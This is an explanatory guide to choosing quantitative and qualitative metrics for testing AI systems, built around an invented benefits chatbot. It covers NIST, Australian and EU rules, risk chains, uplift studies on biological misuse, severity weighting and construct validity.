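# Choosing metrics for AI system testing: matching quantitative and qualitative measures to risks and organisational goals

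## What a metric is and where the choice fits in AI testing

In artificial intelligence (AI) testing, a metric is a defined procedure that turns observations of a system into a value that people use to make decisions. The value may be a number, a rank or a category. The share of questions a chatbot answers correctly is a metric, and so is an expert's verdict of "acceptable" or "not acceptable" if the expert follows a stated procedure. Companies and public agencies use metrics to decide whether to release a system, which of two versions to buy, or whether to switch off a system already running.

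Someone has to choose the metrics before testing starts, and the choice limits what the test can show. A team that counts only correct answers won't learn whether the mistakes mostly affect people who write poor English. No standard set of metrics suits every system, because the right ones depend on what could go wrong and on what the organisation wants the system for.

In an invented example, a government agency that pays housing and disability benefits plans to put a chat assistant on its website. People describe their circumstances, and the assistant tells them which benefits they may qualify for and how to apply. The agency worries most that the assistant might tell someone who qualifies that they don't, and that person might never apply. This is a risk, meaning a possible event considered by how likely it is and how severe its consequences are.

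### The basic terms

The agency in this invented example wants its assistant to be helpful. Helpfulness is a construct, which is a concept that evaluators want to measure but cannot observe directly. They cannot count it as they would count the words in a transcript. Fairness and safety are also constructs.

Evaluators measure a construct through a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for it. The agency could count how often users press a thumbs-up button. This count is easy to collect but may be a poor proxy, because users may well press the button after an answer that is friendly and clear but wrong.

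For the risk of wrongly turning people away, the agency designs a more careful metric. Its staff write 500 test questions, each from the point of view of a person who qualifies for a benefit, and measure the share to which the assistant wrongly replies that the person does not qualify. The procedure includes the choice of questions, the rule for what counts as a wrong refusal, and the person who applies the rule. If the agency changes any of these, it has a different metric, even if people still call it "the error rate".

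A pass limit is a value set before testing that a result must meet for the system to proceed. The agency sets its limit at 2%, or 10 wrong refusals in 500. The test produces 15, which is 3%, so the assistant does not go live.

That 3% is a quantitative measure, a metric whose result is a count, a rate or some other number on which arithmetic is meaningful. A qualitative measure is a systematic description or judgement, such as expert review, observation, or interviews that researchers code by labelling each passage with its theme. A manager's impression after ten minutes of using the assistant does not qualify, because it is not systematic. The agency might instead watch a dozen claimants use the assistant and note where each one gets confused. This could show that people read "you may not qualify" as a final refusal and give up. The count of wrong refusals would miss that failure, since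 the assistant's answer was correct. If reviewers then class each session as "understood" or "misunderstood" under a written rule, the agency can use the resulting category as a metric alongside the 3%.

### Four scales of measurement

Recording a measure as a number does not make it quantitative. When a reviewer gives a rating of "4 out of 5", the type of scale determines whether it makes sense to average that rating with others. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four types of scale in 1946, and his classification is still the usual starting point.

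| Scale | What the values convey | Example | Summaries that make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Different kinds, in no order | Type of mistake: wrong benefit, wrong deadline, wrong form | Counts, shares, the most common kind |
| Ordinal | An order, with gaps of unknown size | A reviewer's rating from 1 (harmful) to 5 (correct and clear) | Also the median, and the share at or above a given rating |
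| Interval | Equal gaps, but an arbitrary zero | Chess-style ratings on a chatbot leaderboard | Also differences and averages |
| Ratio | Equal gaps and a true zero | Seconds taken to reply | Also ratios, such as "twice as long" |

In the leaderboard example, people compare the answers of two chatbots and pick the better one, and a statistical model turns the wins into ratings. Under the Elo formula, which comes from chess, a lead of 100 points means that the stronger system should win about 64% of comparisons, whether the ratings are 1,000 and 1,100 or 1,400 and 1,500. Adding 500 points to every system's rating would change none of these predictions, so a system with double the rating of another can't be called "twice as good" on that basis.

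Ordinal ratings cause the most trouble in practice, because human reviewers produce so many of them. Suppose the invented agency's reviewers rate 100 answers from each of two versions of the assistant. They use 1 for harmful, 2 for wrong, 3 for incomplete, 4 for correct but hard to follow, and 5 for correct and clear. Version A gets 80 fives and 20 ones. Version B gets 100 fours. The averages are

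- Version A: (80 × 5 + 20 × 1) / 100 = 4.2
- Version B: (100 × 4) / 100 = 4.0

and A wins. But the labels 1 to 5 record only an order, so any other rising set of numbers would represent the reviewers' judgements just as faithfully. A team that thinks a harmful answer is far worse than anything else on the list might use 1, 6, 8, 9 and 10. Now A averages (80 × 10 + 20 × 1) / 100 = 8.2 and B averages 9.0. B wins, and no reviewer has changed a single judgement.

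An average of ordinal ratings assumes something about the size of the gaps between them, so whoever reports the average should justify that assumption. One way is to argue for the gaps openly, by deciding how many clear answers it would take to make up for one harmful one. Another is to check whether the gaps matter, by comparing the share of answers that reach each point on the scale or higher. If one version does at least as well at every point and better at some, its average will be higher whatever numbers are assigned to the ratings, as long as higher ratings get higher numbers. The agency can't settle its comparison this way, because A leads on the share of fives (80% to none) while B leads on the share rated 2 or higher (100% to 80%), so someone has to decide how bad a harmful answer is.

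Stevens's rules permit the median for ordinal data, but here the median is 5 for A and 4 for B, which doesn't reflect A's 20 harmful answers. Reporting the share of harmful answers separately would serve the agency better than the mean or the median. Statisticians have disputed how strictly to apply Stevens's rules since the 1950s, and researchers who average five-point ratings often reach the same ranking as they would by other methods. They won't in cases like this one, where one version has many more of both the worst and the best ratings.

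### Where the choice falls in the NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in 2023. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies and responsibilities and runs through the other three.

Evaluators choose metrics in Measure, but most of the information they need comes from Map. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation uses Map to document its goals for the technology, its risk tolerance, and the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact. Under Measure 1.1, it then selects metrics for the risks identified in Map, starting with the most significant. The methods may be quantitative, qualitative or mixed. In Manage, the organisation uses the results to choose a response, from recalibrating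 the system to removing it from use. In the invented example, the agency identifies wrongful refusal as the leading risk in Map, uses the 500 questions to obtain the 3% figure in Measure, and decides in Manage whether to repair the assistant or stop it from answering questions about eligibility.

The rule in item 1.1, "starting with the most significant", is harder to follow than it looks because evaluators are tempted to begin with whatever is easy to count. Under this rule, the agency's 500 questions come before response time, even though the questions take staff weeks to write and check and the server logs already hold the response time of every reply.

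Once governance is in place, NIST allows organisations to carry out the other functions in any order, though it expects most to begin with Map. It also wants them to repeat the process. A test can reveal a risk that nobody had mapped, and that risk then needs its own metric.

Measure also covers the seven characteristics that, in NIST's account, a trustworthy AI system has. The system should do its job correctly and consistently, be safe, withstand attacks and recover from failures, protect privacy, and treat people fairly. People should also be able to find out what it did and who answers for it, and to understand how it reached its outputs. All seven characteristics are constructs, which makes them hard to measure.

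The Playbook, a companion to the framework, suggests actions for each item. For item 1.1, NIST's *Measure* advises organisations to document their criteria for selecting metrics and the metrics they considered but did not use. They should also document, with a justification, any risk or characteristic identified in Map that they will not measure. The framework's own wording also covers those that "cannot" be measured.

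Each entry has a practical use. The invented agency would record that it rejected the thumbs-up count because users often can't tell whether an answer about eligibility is right. If an executive later proposes reporting that count because it looks better than the 3%, the objection is already on file. The agency would also record that it cannot measure, before launch, how many eligible people give up after a wrong refusal. Without that entry, a reader of the test results could take the missing figure to mean that the problem does not exist. An entry under "will not", by contrast, records something the organisation could have measured but chose not to, and others can challenge that choice.

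The same Playbook item advises organisations to define acceptable limits for performance and to say what correction should follow when a system goes outside them. If the agency sets only a 2% limit, staff will know that a result of 3% is a failure, but not whether to retrain the assistant, narrow its task or abandon it.

### Australian and European rules

The Australian Government's AI technical standard covers the choice of metrics in *Statement 12*, "Define success criteria". Criterion 41 requires agencies to identify, assess and select metrics appropriate to the system. According to the standard, a single metric can give false confidence, and irrelevant metrics can raise false alarms. It therefore calls for agencies to analyse the capabilities and limitations of each metric and select several that complement one another.

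*Statement 12* lists eleven groups of candidate metrics. Some, such as harmful outputs, bias and data leaks, would appear on any list of risks. Others, such as financial benefits and the number of daily users, have little to do with harm. Qualitative measures, which include interviewing people and observing them as they use the system, are a separate group. An evaluator who worked only from a list of risks could easily end up with no metric for whether the system is worth having, which this wider list helps prevent.

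Criterion 41 also requires agencies to weigh the metrics against each other and document the trade-offs so that stakeholders understand them. The standard's example is a security system that can fail by missing a cyberattack or by flagging a legitimate user as a threat. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, so the agency has to consider which error would do more damage.

Criteria 42 and 43 are only recommendations ("should"). Agencies should reconsider their metrics as the system moves through its life (42) and verify that the metrics work correctly, including when the AI system does not have enough information (43). For example, suppose a very cautious version of the invented assistant answers "I can't tell from what you've told me" to 300 of the 500 questions and wrongly refuses 5 of the remaining 200. Its error rate is 1% if all 500 questions count, which passes the 2%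 limit, but 2.5% if only the 200 it answered count, which fails. The agency has to decide which calculation the limit uses before it sees either figure.

European Union law makes this kind of advance commitment compulsory for some systems. Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be tested against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often something may happen, such as the agency's 2%. Testing must happen before the system goes on the market or into service. The article doesn't specify a metric or a number, so a provider could technically comply by setting a very lenient limit, as long as it could defend that limit as appropriate to the purpose. But the article rules out choosing the limit after running the test, which neither Measure 1.1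 nor *Statement 12* does as explicitly.

The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. If the invented agency were in the EU, an assistant that assessed individual claims would probably fall under the article, while one that only explained the general rules might not.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, which include benefits, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already regulated by other EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should take their date from the current consolidated text of the Act, not the 2024 version.

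### The change of name and the draft successor

US federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI, because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). In the technology industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but the order defines SI by reference to the existing statutory definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). An ordinary benefits chatbot therefore counts as SI. Some agencies still use both terms. For example, NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified the day after the order, still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

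The framework is also changing. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to AI RMF 1.0, for public comment. The graphic with the announcement still names Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Some changes stem from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which, as NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) notes, instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction could more readily affect Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, than the rule about choosing metrics for the most significant risks first. NIST will update the Playbook after it revises the framework. Until then, an organisation that cites "Measure 1.1" in a contract or test plan would do well to include the version number.

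## From an identified risk to something that can be measured

Organisations usually record identified risks in a risk register, a list that gives each risk a rating and an owner. The entries tend to be short. In the invented example, the agency's register contains the line "Assistant gives wrong eligibility advice. Likelihood: medium. Impact: high. Owner: head of claims." Nobody can test that as it stands, because it doesn't specify which wrong advice matters, who receives it or what happens to them afterwards. Two testers could therefore count quite different things.

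### Writing the risk as a chain

The agency can begin by spelling out how the wrong advice would hurt someone:

1. Output: the assistant tells an eligible person that they don't qualify.
2. Action: the person believes it and doesn't apply.
3. Harm: the person goes without money they are entitled to, and may fall behind on the rent.

The set-up determines how much of this the agency can observe. People use the hypothetical assistant without logging in. It gives advice, and staff decide the claims. The agency expects 10,000 enquiries a month, about 2,000 of them from eligible people asking whether they qualify.

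| Link | What the agency can observe | When | What it still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Whether answers to test enquiries are right | Before launch, within days | That people act on the answers |
| Action | Whether users go on to open the application form | After launch, or earlier with volunteers | That the people who stopped were eligible |
| Harm | Missed payments and rent arrears, through surveys or linked records | Months after launch | That the assistant caused the loss |

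The agency worries most about people who read a wrong refusal and close the browser, but it also knows the least about them. They file no claim, and without a login the agency can't look up whether they were eligible.

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) applies a more detailed chain from safety engineering to AI. The chain runs from a system component to an attribute of that component, a measure of the attribute, a hazard and a harm. A hazard occurs when an attribute leaves its safe range, making harm possible. In the invented example, the component is the assistant's output, the attribute is its correctness about eligibility, and the measure is the share of wrong refusals. A result of 3% against a limit of 2% signals a hazard, but whether anyone is harmed depends on what people do next.

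Rismani and colleagues sorted 791 published measures of AI ethics, taken from 257 academic articles, by where in the system researchers had applied them. About 57% concerned the model, 43% its output and 25% the interaction between users and the output, with some measures counted in more than one category. They found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a single component to a harm users experienced. Only 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. The main search covered papers up to August 2023, so it misses most of the work on today's chatbots, some of which has moved further along the chain from component to harm.

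### Choosing the link to measure

Measures near the output are quick and easy to collect, but evaluators who rely on them have to assume most of the chain from output to harm. The first version of the invented assistant wrongly refused 3% of eligible people, or 60 out of 2,000 a month. If 80% of those refused give up, 48 people a month lose a benefit. If most of them ring the helpline to check and only 10% give up, 6 lose it, although the metric is 3% in both cases.

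A metric on the output can also lead the agency to fix the wrong thing. Suppose the developers add a sentence to every refusal telling people how to get an answer from a member of staff. That might prevent more harm than another month of work on accuracy, but it wouldn't change the 3%.

The agency could try to observe the second link before launch by asking volunteers to play a claimant, showing them a wrong refusal and recording what they do. But the volunteers' rent doesn't depend on the claim, and they know someone is watching. Their behaviour gives a rough idea of how people read the message, but it is a poor guide to how many real claimants would give up.

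Measuring near the harm makes it harder to tell what the assistant caused. Some of the 48 people would never have applied anyway. Other people may claim only because the assistant told them about a benefit they hadn't heard of. To find the net effect, the agency has to compare outcomes with and without the assistant. It could switch the assistant on in half of its regions, chosen at random, and compare the number of successful claims. With enough regions, the two halves should contain similar shares of eligible people, so the agency wouldn't need to know who gave up. The comparison would take months, though, during which people would receive the wrong refusals. People in the other regions might also find the assistant online, which would shrink the measured difference.

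An agency in this position will probably measure the output before launch and use the later links to check its assumptions after launch. The balance changes when a system acts by itself. If the invented assistant could submit or withdraw applications, its mistakes could cause harm without a user acting on them first. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators of such agents to check the results of the agent's actions, such as whether it updated a file correctly, and whether it did what it claims to have done. The benefits agency would therefore need to check the claims database as well as the chat transcript.

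### From a link to a defined metric

After choosing the output, the agency still has to decide what counts as an error (the numerator), how many cases to measure errors against (the denominator), which people to include (the population) and how to rate the seriousness of each error (the severity scale).

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) offers a way to connect the choice of metrics to a risk assessment. It starts from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, an international standard under which companies assess a harm by its scale (how severe it is), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (whether anyone can put it right), and it adds likelihood. It uses the rate of undesirable outputs as a proxy for likelihood, a severity score for scale, and differences in performance between social groups for scope. It leaves remediability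 out of the metrics because that depends on the organisation using the model. For example, a newspaper with careful editors can catch an error that another newspaper would print.

To try out the framework, Raman and colleagues had five language models write headlines for articles from 14 news outlets. The articles covered Donald Trump's false claim, made in a debate in September 2024, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. On the three-level severity scale, a headline could state that the claim was false, discredit it indirectly, or, at worst, leave it uncorrected. The models left it uncorrected in 18.5% of headlines overall, with rates from 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 24.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. To measure scope, the researchers counted how many of the uncorrected headlines also named the targeted group. Claude had the highest rate of references to ethnicity,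 at 72.8%, compared with 51.9% for GPT-4o.

These last two figures are percentages of each model's failures, and the comparison could change if they were percentages of all headlines. For Claude, 72.8% of failures is about 10% of all its headlines (0.138 × 0.728). GPT-4o's failure rate was between Claude's and Llama's, so between 7% and 13% of all its headlines both repeated the claim uncorrected and named the group. Either model could therefore be the worse of the two. An editor who wants to know how often readers will meet such a headline needs the share of all headlines, while a developer studying how a model fails may prefer the share of failures. Small differences mean little in either case, because the keyword method used to sort the headlines matched human labels only about 79% of the time.

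The gap between groups is an incomplete measure of scope, because an error that affects every group equally produces no gap, even if it reaches a million people. Raman and colleagues do consider the size of the affected population when they choose which tasks to test, and an evaluator would do well to report that number alongside the gap.

The invented agency writes 2,000 test enquiries in the mix it expects from the public. A wrong refusal can occur only in the 400 where an eligible person asks whether they qualify. Two wrong refusals would be 0.1% of all enquiries but 0.5% of those 400. The agency's 2% limit applies to eligible people, so it divides the number of wrong refusals by 400.

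The population is easy to get wrong because staff write differently from claimants. A caseworker might type "Am I eligible for housing benefit if I work part-time?", while a claimant might type "can i get help w rent i do 2 days". If every test enquiry is written like the caseworker's, the result describes how the assistant treats caseworkers. The agency bases the wording of its test enquiries on real letters and calls. It also writes some enquiries twice, once in fluent English and once in limited English, to measure the difference in results.

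It uses two severity levels. A minor error wastes the user's time, as when the assistant names the wrong form. A severe error could cost an eligible person a payment. Wrong refusals and deadlines that are too late are severe. A deadline that is too early is minor because it only makes someone hurry.

Raman and colleagues keep remediability out of their metrics, but the agency can consider it when judging how serious an error is. If the law let people backdate a late claim by a year, most of those who missed a deadline would recover their money, and the agency could reasonably class that error as minor.

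### Screening the candidates

By now the agency has more candidate metrics than it has the resources to use. They include the thumbs-up count, response time, the 2,000 enquiries, sessions in which staff watch claimants use the assistant, and the regional trial.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes how EU regulators could screen such options. The law requires these regulators to keep the burdens they impose in proportion to their purpose. An evaluation is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk, necessary if no other evaluation gives as much with less burden, and balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit. Mougan and colleagues judge the information by whether the evaluation is realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous. Burden covers the resources an evaluation takes and how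 far it intrudes on the provider's business or its users.

They wrote for regulators of the most advanced general-purpose models, but an organisation testing a single application can use most of the same criteria:

- Relevance, which Mougan and colleagues call specificity, rules out the thumbs-up count.
- Sensitivity rules out a set of a hundred easy questions that every version answers correctly, and equally a set so hard that every version fails.
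- Realism favours enquiries based on claimants' own words.
- Feasibility rules out the regional trial for now, because the assistant has to be live before anyone can run it.
- Cost includes intrusion. Recording people while they discuss their disabilities asks more of them than having staff write test enquiries.

Another criterion, which is not on Mougan and colleagues' list, is whether any result would change what the organisation does. Suppose the agency would launch with any response time under ten seconds, and early logs show about three. A more precise measurement would not change its decision to launch. Managers can check this by writing down beforehand what they would do after a good result and after a bad one. If the action is the same, they can drop the metric, unless the law requires it.

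Mougan and colleagues also suggest running cheap tests first and moving to costlier ones only when the results justify it. Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in software. One test, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the sections of code that contain a planted flaw. Real attackers get no such help, so success is only a weak sign of danger, but a model that fails with this help is unlikely to succeed without it. A second test, BountyBench, is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and takes more effort to set up. A third, CyberGym, covers many more flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could require only the first test unless other evidence pointed to a higher risk.

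A model that clearly fails an easy hacking test is probably not much use to a hacker, so the failure is reassuring. A benefits assistant that fails easy questions about benefits, however, is not ready for the public, and the agency does not need a trial with claimants to learn that. In both cases, passing the easy test shows little.

This kind of screening removes the clearly worse options, but choosing among the rest still requires judgement. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a settled method for deciding how much information is enough, or when two evaluations are equally informative.

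### What benchmarks and trials found about biological misuse

Research on biological misuse shows how much findings about a risk can depend on which step towards harm is tested. Governments and AI companies worry that a model could help a novice do dangerous laboratory work. The model would have to give good advice, the novice would have to carry it out, and someone would have to use the result to cause harm. Nobody can ethically test the last step.

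Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, test the advice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test. In the 2026 study itself, 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on difficult problems on screen for up to 13 hours. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often scored higher alone than the people using them did, so even in on-screen work participants did not benefit from all of the models' ability.

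Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together modelled a procedure with potential for misuse. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Before the trial started, the researchers registered completion of a core sequence of three tasks as their main measure.

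In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial doesn't support the conclusion that the models turned novices into capable laboratory workers, which a regulator might have drawn from the benchmark results alone. But it doesn't show that the models made no difference either. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with either a large benefit or a large hindrance. In Mougan and colleagues' terms, the main measure was realistic but not very sensitive, because the task was too hard.

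Hong and colleagues recovered some sensitivity by looking at partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the group with AI models. Using a statistical model, they estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that access to the AI models helped people progress. They describe this analysis as exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. Still, it suggests that evaluators who expect the final outcome to be rare could define the intermediate steps before the trial and count those as well.

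The two studies also used different tasks and participants and measured success differently, so the move into the laboratory can't explain all of the contrast between "four times as accurate" and "no significant difference". Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups in their study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

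Researchers call this kind of trial an uplift study because it measures how much better people perform with an AI system than without it. Such studies are expensive. Based on average attendance, Hong and colleagues' participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and the team paid them by the hour. The results also become outdated quickly. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and newer models were available by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

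For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. One problem they raised is that the system can change during a study. This happened in both biology studies, where companies released new models and the researchers let participants use them. Another problem is that people in the comparison group may use AI anyway. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using it occasionally for help with the study. Excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions, but the problem will probably grow as AI tools become harder to avoid. The interviewees also pointed out that people get better at using AI over time, so a trial with novices today may understate what novices could do next year.

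Common rules for such trials are only now taking shape. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard framework that draws on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. In a notice of 24 November 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, NIST asks for comments by 22 February 2027 on the first public draft of its own guidance, SP 2400-801. An earlier NIST draft, AI 800-2, deals with the output end of the chain. NIST took comments on it until 31 March 2026 under the title *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

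Most organisations cannot run a trial on this scale. They have to decide how much to rely on a measure near the output, and that depends partly on which mistake they fear more. If the possible harm is catastrophic, a high benchmark score may justify precautions before anyone has shown that novices can use the advice, because waiting for the trial could do more harm than a false alarm.

### Weighting errors by severity

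In the invented example, the agency repairs its assistant after the failed test and ends up with two new candidates, version A and version B. It runs both on the 2,000 enquiries and gets the following results:

| | Minor errors | Severe errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 40 | 2 | 42 / 2,000 = 2.1% |
| Version B | 80 | 0 | 80 / 2,000 = 4.0% |

Both of A's severe errors are wrong refusals. They amount to 0.5% of the 400 enquiries from eligible people, so both versions meet the 2% limit, and the agency has to choose between them. A looks almost twice as good on the plain error rate.

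That comparison treats naming the wrong form as no better than turning away someone who qualifies. The agency can correct this by giving each severe error a weight, which says how many minor errors are as bad as one severe error. With a weight of 50, the scores are

- Version A: 40 × 1 + 2 × 50 = 140
- Version B: 80 × 1 + 0 × 50 = 80

and since a lower score is better, B wins.

People will reasonably ask why the weight is 50, but the agency can first work out how much the exact figure matters. The two versions tie when 40 + 2w = 80, so w = 20. The agency should prefer B if the weight is above 20 and A if it is below. Someone who thinks the right weight is 30 and someone who thinks it is 200 should therefore both choose B.

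The weight also has to cover the links that the agency didn't measure. Suppose its staff and a claimants' group agree that losing a benefit is as bad as 100 wrong forms. A wrong refusal causes that loss only if the person gives up. If the agency assumes that half of them do, the weight is 100 × 0.5 = 50. If evidence collected after launch then shows that only 15% give up, because most people ring the helpline, the weight falls to 15. The scores become 70 for A and 80 for B, which makes A the better version. The choice depends on whether more or less than 20% of wrongly refused people give up, so the agency should try hardest to find out that percentage.

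The ranking is also fragile because it depends on two answers out of 2,000. If each version had made one severe error, A would have scored 90 and B 130, so the agency has to check whether it has run enough enquiries to tell the versions apart.

Singapore AISI recommends a simpler rule for the worst failures. Evaluators list the scenarios that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and if any of them occurs in testing, the developers fix the problem and test again. If the agency put wrong refusals on that list, the developers would have to fix and retest version A, and nobody would need to agree on a weight. But if followed strictly, the rule would favour a version with 1,000 minor errors over one with a single severe error. The agency would need a separate limit on minor errors to prevent that.

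The invented agency's plan puts each risk next to its measure and records what the measure leaves out, as NIST's Playbook advises.

| Risk | Measure | Left unmeasured before launch |
|---|---|---|
| An eligible person hears that they don't qualify | Wrong refusals among the 400 enquiries from eligible people | How many people give up as a result |
| A user misses a deadline | Answers that give a date later than the true one, counted as severe errors | How many users check the date elsewhere |
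| A user fills in the wrong form | Wrong forms named, counted as minor errors | Time lost by users and staff |
| People with limited English get worse answers | Difference in error rates between paired enquiries in fluent and limited English | People whom the language barrier keeps off the website altogether |
| A user reads a correct answer as a refusal | Share of observed sessions that reviewers class as "misunderstood" | How often this happens when nobody is watching |
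| The assistant reduces the number of successful claims overall | None until a regional trial after launch | The whole effect |

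## Checking that a metric measures the concept it is named for

A team can define a metric precisely, test the system on realistic cases and still measure something other than what the metric's name suggests. BBQ, a bias benchmark from 2022, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. When AI companies release a model, they often report its accuracy on BBQ as their only evidence about bias. But *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the BBQ ranking resembled the rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. A company might therefore improve its "bias" result by making its model better at reasoning, without making it less biased.

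Construct validity is the degree to which a metric supports conclusions about the concept it is named for. Reliability doesn't guarantee it, because two reviewers can agree on every answer while both apply a rule that tests for something other than that concept.

The invented benefits agency faces a smaller version of the problem. It counts wrong refusals, but its managers will want to conclude that the assistant gives sound advice about eligibility. An assistant that answered "I can't tell" to everyone would make no wrong refusals without giving sound advice.

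### Four levels between an idea and a number

Social scientists have spent decades measuring ideas that people argue about, such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of generative AI have the same kind of task and should borrow the same tools. They adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

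1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by a term.
2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, including the observable signs that count and how they combine.
3. The measurement instrument is whatever evaluators use to record those signs, such as instructions for annotators, a program that classifies text, or a scoring rule.
4. The measurements are the values that come out.

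Evaluators move from one level to the next by systematising the concept (choosing the definition), operationalising it (building the instrument) and applying the instrument to examples. They also interrogate the definition, the instrument and the results, and revise whatever is at fault.

In Wallach and colleagues' main example, a team wants to measure how much a chatbot demeans social groups. The background concept covers every social group and every view of what is demeaning. To systematise it, the team might choose three groups: women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The team uses research in linguistics and psychology to list patterns that demeaning text follows, such as likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. It then counts how often each pattern occurs in a reply and adds up the counts. A reply that likens women to animals twice and to a disease once scores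 3.

Adding up the counts is a decision about what "demeaning" means, because it scores a reply with three mild comparisons as three times as demeaning as a reply with one vicious comparison. If the team has written this rule down, a disability campaigner could object to it without knowing anything about software. Wallach and colleagues separate the definition from the instrument mainly because few people outside the technical team can challenge a definition that exists only in a program or a set of annotation instructions.

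To operationalise the concept, the team must decide who will do the counting. Linguists are good at spotting patterns, members of the three groups know from experience what demeans them, and crowdworkers are cheaper but may need more training. The team then writes instructions with examples and counterexamples, and pilots them.

Before applying the instrument, the team needs replies to score. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) extends Adcock and Collier's framework to AI systems, where choosing the sample takes more thought than in studies that start from existing data. A random sample of ordinary conversations would show how often users meet demeaning text. Developers who want to block such text would find replies to people trying to provoke the chatbot more useful. Before launch there are no ordinary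 conversations to sample, and the team can't simply replay messages sent to another chatbot, because what people write depends on the replies they have already had. Some teams simulate users instead, but then they have to check that the simulated users behave like real ones.

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. They give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping. The benchmarks' creators gave only a general definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to decide whether, for instance, a true generalisation counts. One resulting CrowS-Pairs item, mentioned in *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), is a sentence stating that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most people there are Muslim. A model may prefer this sentence to an altered version just because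 the original is true.

### Seven lenses of validity

Evaluators have to judge the metric on indirect evidence because nobody can look up the true amount of demeaning text in a reply. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of such evidence, which they call lenses.

| Lens | What the evaluator asks | A finding that would count against the metric of demeaning text |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs |
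| Content validity | Does it cover the important parts of the concept, and nothing else, and combine them properly? | People with disabilities say the list should include calling them "inspirational" |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same or a similar concept? | A program that looks for the same patterns gives very different counts |
| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from measures of other concepts? | The scores are almost the same as scores for hostile text in general |
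| Predictive validity | Does it predict something outside the metric that should go with the concept? | The scores don't help to predict whether the user's message mentioned one of the groups |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it confirm what people already know about the concept? | Users are known to complain about demeaning text, but high-scoring replies draw no more complaints than others |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people build and use it? | Developers block high-scoring text, and disabled users can no longer get help with writing about their own lives |

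Predictive and hypothesis validity overlap a good deal, so an evaluator needn't worry much about which one a check tests. It matters more to find out whether a failed check is due to the instrument or the definition behind it. If high-scoring replies draw no extra complaints, for example, the team can repeat the check with another instrument built on the same definition. If complaints rise with the new scores, the original instrument was the problem, and if they don't, the definition may be wrong.

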